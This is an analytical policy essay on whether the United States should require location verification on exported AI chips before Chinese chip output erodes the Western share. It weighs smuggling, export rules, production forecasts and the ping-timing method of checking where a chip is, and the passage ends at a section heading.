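# Requiring location verification on exported AI chips before Western chips lose their lead

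## The argument for acting now and the background to it

AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images and suit AI because they do a very large number of calculations at once. Compared with the GPUs in gaming computers, the data-centre versions have special circuits for AI work and faster access to more memory. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most AI chips. They are manufactured mostly in Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

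Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, moving over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 by one estimate. Location verification, meaning any method of confirming that an exported chip is where its export terms allow it to be, is a proposed remedy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the idea. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan advised the government to "explore" such features, as TimesLIVE reported in *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. In mid-November 2026 negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December, according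 to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

One argument for acting now is that a US requirement can reach most advanced AI computing only while the world buys American chip designs. If buyers move to Chinese chips, the rule will cover less and less of that computing. On this view, the US has a limited time to act, and if it waits for better evidence, the rule may no longer cover much of it.

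### From the designer to the data centre

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or buy through distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as three major distributors. They rarely sell to end customers and instead supply resellers, which are mostly small firms and operate all over the world. A chip that takes the longest route changes hands four times on its way to the end customer. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity. He adds that manufacturing the chips outside the United States makes it much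 harder for American law enforcement to notice a diverted chip or to step in.

The route ends at a data centre. Its owner may be a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips that it has installed in data centres. Either can rent the chips to a customer in another country, who uses them over a network while the chips stay where they are. This is called remote access.

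What an owner can do with AI chips depends heavily on how many are in one place. Barnett (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *The Closing Window*, puts the number of GPUs needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000, while a finished model can run on only a few. Known smuggling covers much of that range. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that shipments vary from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go directly into a data centre.

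### What the controls restrict and what BIS can see

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and at first covered China and a few other countries under American arms embargoes. A chip needs a licence if its computing speed, or its speed relative to its size, is above a certain level. Nvidia responded with slower models for the Chinese market. One of them, the H20, stayed under the limit until 2025. The Commerce Department then restricted it too, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that surprised American investors. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*. The administration reversed that restriction within months and has since allowed sales to China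 of the H200, a considerably stronger chip.

The list of countries subject to chip export controls has grown, shrunk and grown again. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* counts some form of restriction on all but 18 countries in 2025. This was due to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

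The regulation that withdrew it took effect on 19 November 2026 and adds two controls. First, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that controlled chips may move to a place or owner that their export terms forbid. Buyers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The second control covers remote access, and requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units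 of total processing performance, the official measure of computing speed, according to a law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Burga equates 26.9 million units with 1,700 H100 chips, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

All this applies even to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November regulation keeps the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing.

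Checking whether anyone obeys such rules is harder than writing them. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies and occasional checks on overseas users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings record the quantities shipped over time but not which chips are in a given building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory. Only one class of approved foreign data centres must keep one and report to BIS twice a year.

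Liability also weakens along the supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but to prove a violation BIS would need access to their records, and perhaps a visit, both of which depend on another government's cooperation. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to be too little.

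Smugglers exploit these gaps in a fairly standard way. Grunewald writes in Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Physical inspections don't reliably prevent this. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

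### The five premises

This blind spot is the basis for location checks, but the argument for requiring them now depends on further claims. The full argument is as follows.

1. Western chips, that is, AI chips designed by American firms, now supply most of the world's advanced AI computing.
2. Their share will fall as Chinese output grows.
3. A location check is workable, and is cheapest and surest to require before sale.
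4. Location checks would bring gains that last.
5. The requirement would not itself shrink the Western share by enough to cancel those gains.

If all five premises hold, the United States should require location checks now. The first two explain why the power exists and why it is temporary. If the Western share were not expected to fall, location checks might still be a good idea, but Congress would not need to hurry. The third explains why the moment of sale matters, since a seller can still insist on a feature that a later owner has no reason to add. The fourth has to include the word "last" because a gain that disappeared along with the American lead would hardly justify a rush. The fifth is needed because location checks are meant to preserve leverage and would defeat that purpose if they used it up.

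No advocate appears to have set out all five premises together, so the list is reconstructed from people who defend some of them. Barnett comes closest. He argues that governments may one day want to restrain AI development, that they can do so only if they know where the chips are, and that they should therefore build location tracking into the next generation of chips before hardware spreads further. He also thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar reason for the third premise. Bottlenecks in the supply chain make it possible to fit a mechanism to every new chip, but old chips must be found before one can be added, through owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

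The AI company Anthropic told the Commerce Department in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the "strategic window for export controls is now—not later." Its reasons were that American chips were well ahead of Chinese ones and that very powerful AI might arrive by 2027. This supports the premise that Western chips are dominant now and gives a reason to act quickly, though the urgency comes mainly from the expected speed of AI progress and depends little on any forecast of Chinese chip sales. Anthropic's argument is also for restricting exports, which is different from requiring location verification on exported chips.

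The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives the fullest defence of the bill itself. It states that the United States holds 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent, and that China depends on the West for over 90 per cent of its capacity. The dependence figure is more useful for the first premise, because the capacity shares show where the computers are but not who designed their chips. The figures are undated. The group also calls location checks proven technology, a stronger claim than that of CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which finds them feasible and useful for generating leads but subject to "significant shortcomings". Nvidia's private view seems to be closer to the group's. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had told him they could build what it requires, according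 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Most of the bill's supporters do not claim that American dominance is about to fade, and several say the reverse. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes the former official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. American companies could still lose market share while their lead in quality grows, for instance if Beijing steers Chinese buyers to domestic chips regardless of quality. But anyone who cites McGuire's forecast as a reason to pass the bill immediately needs another explanation for the urgency.

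*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, gives the clearest statement of the idea that chip leverage is temporary. It argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the belief in chips as a permanent chokepoint. However, it concludes that governments should stop relying on any single point of control. The same premise can support either using the leverage while it lasts or investing in something else, and which is wiser depends on how much a location check would achieve in the time left.

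### Three different windows

People use the phrase "closing window" to describe at least three situations. The windows close for different reasons and depend on the five premises to different degrees.

The first case is the chips that American firms sell legally into China. For these, the window lasts as long as Chinese companies still want them and Beijing still lets them buy. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the H200 sales help Chinese AI developers in the short term and do not appear to alter China's drive to replace American technology with its own. This version of the argument needs all five premises, and the fourth is the weakest. Burga estimates that signal timing can locate a chip only to within tens to hundreds of miles, so it could confirm that an H200 is still in China but not who is using it. He advises against relying on built-in mechanisms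 for exports to China, because a determined state may find a way round them. The fifth premise is also in doubt, because Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of backdoors in 2025. However, if Chinese buyers are going to leave anyway, a location requirement would make American firms lose only sales that were due to end soon.

The Chip Security Act is mainly about chips sold to third countries, from which smugglers may divert them to China. Diversion is happening now, and every shipment without a check adds to the stock of chips that BIS cannot track. That is reason enough to act early even if the Western share never falls, so this version of the argument barely needs the second premise. It does need buyers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil to want Western chips, and it depends fully on the premises about workability, gains and backfire. A rapid Chinese advance would weaken it, because catching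 smuggled American chips is worthwhile only while Chinese developers cannot get equally good ones at home. The gains in the fourth premise would therefore run out sooner if the second premise came true quickly.

The window may also close for political reasons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and added, "That context may not exist for much longer." Since then, the government has approved the H200 for China, but it has also placed five more countries under licence and extended its controls to remote access. If Winter-Levy is right, Washington may lose interest before Nvidia loses its market share.

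Barnett is concerned with a third case, a future international agreement to limit AI development, whose parties would have to count the world's AI chips and prove the count to one another. Avellar and Grunewald also mention this possibility and see export enforcement as a place to test the methods. An agreement of this kind needs the first premise to hold in a strong form, because an American rule would cover only Western chips, and Chinese-made chips could be counted only with China's consent. The export requirement would also leave out chips in American data centres, which Barnett says hold the majority. Washington could count those under domestic law, but a rival government would want its own proof.

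Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and no chips are retired. Two years after a location verification requirement begins, unchecked chips would make up a quarter of the stock, and their share would keep shrinking, whether the rule started this year or next. But starting a year later would permanently double their number. Barnett argues that the number matters more than the share, because enough hidden chips for one large training run could defeat an agreement even if they were a small fraction of the total. The number needed is also falling. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability drops by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signals because nobody knows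 where the point of no return lies.

His version calls for a much stricter mechanism than the bill does, one that is always on and requires a chip to prove its location to work at all. Foreign buyers have more to fear from a chip that stops working when it cannot report its location than from one that merely fails to report it, so the version that promises the largest gain also carries the greatest risk of driving customers away.

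### The backfire objection

The main objection to requiring location checks is that the requirement would itself push buyers away from Western chips and so destroy the lead it depends on, contrary to the fifth premise. CSIS gives the fullest account of how buyers could come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation, while suppliers elsewhere present their own as neutral and Beijing cites even limited tracking as proof that China and other countries need independent technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) similarly warns of damage to "global trust" in American semiconductors. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects to a government mandate because it would suggest deepening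 official control over American AI products. Supporters answer that the alternative to tracking is seldom free trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which also drives demand towards Chinese chips, or approve them and accept smuggling, whereas with checks it could safely approve more. The two sides therefore disagree about how many sales the checks would lose, how many they would make possible, and how many of the lost buyers would have gone to Chinese suppliers anyway.

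## How long Western chips are likely to dominate

Western chips supply nearly all of the world's advanced AI computing. The case for acting now depends on this lead and on the prediction that their share will fall as Chinese output grows. That has already happened inside China, but the most detailed forecasts show no fall worldwide before 2028 and only a modest one by 2030.

### Shares of the world's AI computing

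Analysts usually state computing power in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiply the result by the number of chips. The research group Epoch AI has combined customs records with Chinese production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

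Those shares count chips by location, not by designer. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 count by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese firms have sold about 904,000 H100 equivalents of chips they designed, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Chinese designs would then make up about 4.5 per cent of the total, and American designs nearly all the rest.

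The balance has hardly changed in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 880,000 H100 equivalents this year and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. If Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese production, as the same analysis assumes, the whole Chinese industry will produce about 1.1 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of them in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year. The Western share of new computing power is therefore still above 95 per cent.

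### Shares of sales inside China

Chinese buyers have moved quickly to domestic chips. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025 and would fall to 8 per cent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a June forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' combined share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Chinese chip companies would have 56 per cent, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies for their own use would make up the other 23 per cent. By August, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90 per cent of the market.

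These estimates are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese outlet Guancha, reports that Nvidia sold 2.2 million of the 4 million chips sold in China in 2025, or 55 per cent, and Huawei sold 812,000. But ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s in the entire time it could legally sell them. The larger figure presumably includes smuggled chips or weaker models. Still, all the sources show the foreign share falling steeply, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that his company's share had reached zero. Nvidia has since begun to deliver small batches of the H200, worth less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

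### Why counting chips misleads

The 1.5 million H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s, because it takes nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. Counting chips would therefore greatly overstate what China gained from them. Reports about Huawei can also mislead, because some count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and each of Huawei's leading chips contains two. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. That is enough for 800,000 chips, about half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI now expects.

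Huawei's current AI chip is the Ascend 950. The version with the faster memory, the 950DT, can perform 2 quadrillion calculations a second on four-bit numbers, a low-precision format. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion, about seven times as many, so 100,000 950DTs can do about as many of these calculations as 14,800 B300s.

The H100 doesn't support four-bit calculation, so the chips are compared here on eight-bit operations. The Ascend 950 performs 1 quadrillion of these a second and the H100 performs 1.979 quadrillion, so one Ascend 950 equals 0.51 of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, equivalent to about 540,000 H100s. It also expects 430,000 of the older Ascend 910C, each equal to about 0.77 of an H100, which adds 330,000. The total of 870,000 is close to the published estimate of 880,000.

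Peak speed is an imperfect measure of a chip's performance. When a trained model generates text, the limit is often how fast the chip can read its memory, and the B300 reads memory only twice as fast as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, both provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its newest design joins 8,192 Ascends, which on paper equal about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. However, distant chips in such a system share network links that may be congested.

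Nvidia has an advantage in software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. This advantage may be shrinking. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek has since released tools that make Ascend chips easier to use, and Huawei's chip design arm says that leading AI laboratories depend less on Nvidia's software than they did two years ago.

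### What limits Chinese output

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for most of its dies. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

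Yield, the proportion of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A process that yields 70 per cent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only about 12 per cent on an AI die of 800 square millimetres. This is probably why Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, while similar chips take about three months at TSMC.

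Even so, SMIC can probably make more dies than Huawei can use. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed beside the dies to supply them with data quickly, is scarcer.

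Until now Huawei has relied mostly on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks, largely from Samsung, before the United States banned such sales at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its part of the stockpile this year. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate, only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can already produce in quantity. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

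### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

The independent estimates for 2026 mostly agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI puts the figure at about 1 per cent in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei would then produce around 1 million H100 equivalents, hardly more than this year, because new Chinese memory would do little more than replace the stockpile. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach 11 per cent.

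Nvidia gave the US government a very different forecast when it asked for permission to sell advanced chips to China. In a report that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand." The report gave no date and did not mention how much slower Huawei's chips are. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stress the threat.

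The forecasts differ because Nvidia's is based on dies and SMIC's factories, while the others consider memory and the speed of each chip. They do not differ mainly over how fast Chinese production is growing now. TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to rise by more than 83 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to rise by 88 per cent. If memory were no obstacle and SMIC delivered two million working dies a month, Huawei could make 12 million chips a year, twice the number Nvidia will sell in 2026. Even on these favourable assumptions, Huawei could not supply the world, because at 0.51 H100s each its chips would provide about 6 million H100 equivalents, only a quarter of Nvidia's output.

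The low forecasts depend heavily on Nvidia's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028, more than four times as many as in 2026. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 4 per cent instead of 1. The assumption matters much more by 2030, when Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That is 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output but more than half of its 2026 output. A long slump in Western investment could therefore raise China's share faster than any breakthrough at SMIC.

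Huawei's published plans do not suggest that it will catch up in quality. It will launch two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024. Huawei's main hope for the longer term is to stack dies, since much of the equipment needed is outside US controls, but it does not plan to do this in an AI chip until 2030.

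### Where China's computing power comes from

Chinese companies can also use Western chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. ChinaTalk added these to domestically made chips, using company reports to estimate legal sales and domestic production, and simulations to estimate smuggling and rental. A separate estimate based on the computing needs of Chinese AI models came to nearly the same total, about 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

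| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

On these figures, Western chips provide about two thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies. This is well below the dependence of over 90 per cent on the West that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites, though many of the Chinese-designed chips contain Taiwanese dies or Korean memory.

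Smuggled and rented chips together come to 52 per cent in the table. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026), Erich Grunewald similarly writes that the two probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale in December 2025. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a year of legal H200 sales has added less than 2 per cent to China's total.

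Estimates of smuggling are rough. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central figure is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI made two calculations. The first added up allegations of diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the number of known sellers by the size of typical deals. The results overlap substantially but don't match.

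Rental is even harder to measure. American cloud companies own around 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but they do not publish how much of that capacity Chinese customers use. Each percentage point rented to Chinese customers would be 160,000 H100 equivalents, more than a third of all the AI compute China has legally imported. The US government does not seem to know the share either. In August 2026, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

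Rented Western chips may soon matter more to Chinese developers than chips made in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that foreign cloud capacity available to China will grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The increase alone would be twice Huawei's output this year. If the forecast is right, Chinese developers will depend on Western chips more in 2027 than they do now, even as they stop buying them. However, the forecast dates from October, before BIS required licences for large data centres that serve Chinese companies.

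### How long chips stay in use

Estimates of how long AI chips last in use differ widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* quotes an unnamed Google architect as saying that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, according to SpaceDaily. SpaceDaily also cites a Meta study that found 9 per cent of chips failing each year, a rate at which about 62 per cent would still work after five years. Goedecke, a software engineer, has collected examples of chips lasting longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which came out in 2020, and Google has reported running eight-year-old chips at full load.

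Owners may also replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that where electricity is scarce, a data centre can earn more by using the same power for newer, more efficient chips. Someone with cheaper power or no access to newer models may then buy the old chips and keep using them. Chinese companies that can't legally get the latest Nvidia chips have good reason to keep older ones running.

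Because chips stay in use for a long time, the mix of chips in use changes more slowly than the mix being sold. In China, for example, foreign suppliers may have only a tenth to a fifth of this year's sales, but Western chips still provide half of the computing power physically in the country, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

Worldwide the delay is much shorter, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If the Western share of sales dropped suddenly from 95 to 75 per cent, the Western share of the installed base would be about 83 per cent a year later. If sales were flat and chips lasted five years, it would still be 91 per cent. Long chip lives therefore do little to protect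 the Western share during the boom, but would protect it considerably more if the boom ended.

### How long each window stays open

The window for requiring location verification on chips sold legally into China has nearly closed. The 40,000 H200s that have arrived make up about 1.4 per cent of China's computing power, and a new requirement could not reach the Western chips already there. Decisions in Washington and Beijing, rather than Chinese supply, closed the market and could reopen it. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that the company cannot meet demand even at home, according to ServerNews, and Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the US licensing terms would allow sales of almost 1 million H200s, more computing power than Huawei will produce this year. They also warn that each added layer of monitoring can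 shorten how long American firms have influence in China.

Slow Chinese output should keep Western chips dominant in third countries until at least 2028. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but Xu says that Chinese customers come first and that the company supplies only a limited number of buyers abroad. Huawei also has few chips to spare. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, just one Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in about three years. Even if none of them were faster than H100s, replacing them would take about 270,000 Ascend 950s, nearly a fifth of Huawei's production for 2026. Beijing could still direct a few large shipments to countries it wanted to win over, and these might matter diplomatically long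 before they changed the world totals.

Chinese chip output is growing slowly, which weakens one reason for hurrying. If Huawei will not take many foreign customers before 2028, Congress could wait a year without losing much of the market that a requirement would cover. The better reason to act soon is that chips are already being diverted, and checks against diversion should stay useful for as long as Chinese chips remain scarce.

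The Western share is likely to stay above 90 per cent until at least 2028, but there are already enough chips outside it to pose a problem for a future agreement to limit AI development. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and could reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, but by Barnett's figures it may be enough to train a leading model. An American requirement could therefore not cover every large cluster in the world, even if it began now.

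A location verification requirement could still limit how many Western chips go unchecked, but delay would let many more be sold without it. By the end of 2026, the world will have bought at least 43 million H100 equivalents, counting only Nvidia's sales for this year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers will add about one and a half times as much computing power in 2027 as in all previous years combined.

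## How a chip's location can be checked

The leading way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This works for chips that are running, connected to the internet and well away from China's borders. Nvidia can probably add the check by software to most of the chips it has already sold. The check doesn't work on chips that are switched off, and a slow reply cannot prove that a chip has gone to China. The argument's third premise is that a check is workable and is cheapest and surest to require before sale. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a check is workable better than the claim that it must be required before sale.

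### How the ping-based method works

Ping-based location verification measures how long an AI chip takes to reply to a ping, a short message sent by a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location. An unsigned design note describes how a check would run. It builds on the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and on interviews with seven professors.

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server. The owner has to set the data centre's firewall to allow this, because firewalls usually block such traffic.
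2. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it and a certificate from its manufacturer. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The landmark sends a challenge that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result. Other landmarks in the region do the same.
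6. Software converts the times into distances and compares the area where the chip could be with the site that the export terms allow.

The landmark keeps just the fastest reply because congestion and detours can only lengthen a round trip. The landmark can also do all the timing, so nobody has to trust a clock inside the chip. Most GPUs can't run the exchange by themselves, so a general-purpose processor in the same server passes messages between the GPU and the network. The designers must make sure this processor only relays what the GPU has signed and never holds a copy of the key.

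### From time to distance

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply comes back after t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 300t km. Half of that was the outward journey, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

300t ÷ 2 = 150t km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within t milliseconds can be at most 100t km away. The time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, so each millisecond of it adds 100 km to this limit, or 150 km to the limit for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum.

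Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A message and its reply take at least 3 milliseconds through fibre. Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so suppose they take 8. The chip is then within 800 km of Singapore by the fibre limit, and within 1,200 km by the more cautious limit for light in empty space. The island of Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

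If the chips had really gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, no reply could come back in 8 milliseconds, because light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip and a signal in fibre would need 26. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the fibre limit would be 4,000 km, a radius around Singapore that includes Shenzhen but also Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Manila. The chips would have failed a test that chips in Kuala Lumpur should pass, which is a reason to investigate but not proof that they were in China.

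A regulator could decide in advance how quickly a chip must reply to pass. *AI Compute Governance*, an article on the forum LessWrong, calculates the limit in milliseconds by dividing the round-trip distance to the forbidden border, in kilometres, by 300. For a landmark in Singapore and a border almost 2,000 km away, the limit is about 13 milliseconds.

IAPS worked through a similar case with measured network times. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way to reach a landmark in Osaka. By the fibre limit, a chip in Tokyo would therefore be within 933 km of the landmark, which makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, for a limit of 4,848 km, more than three times the actual distance of about 1,360 km.

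### Why a chip can seem farther away but not nearer

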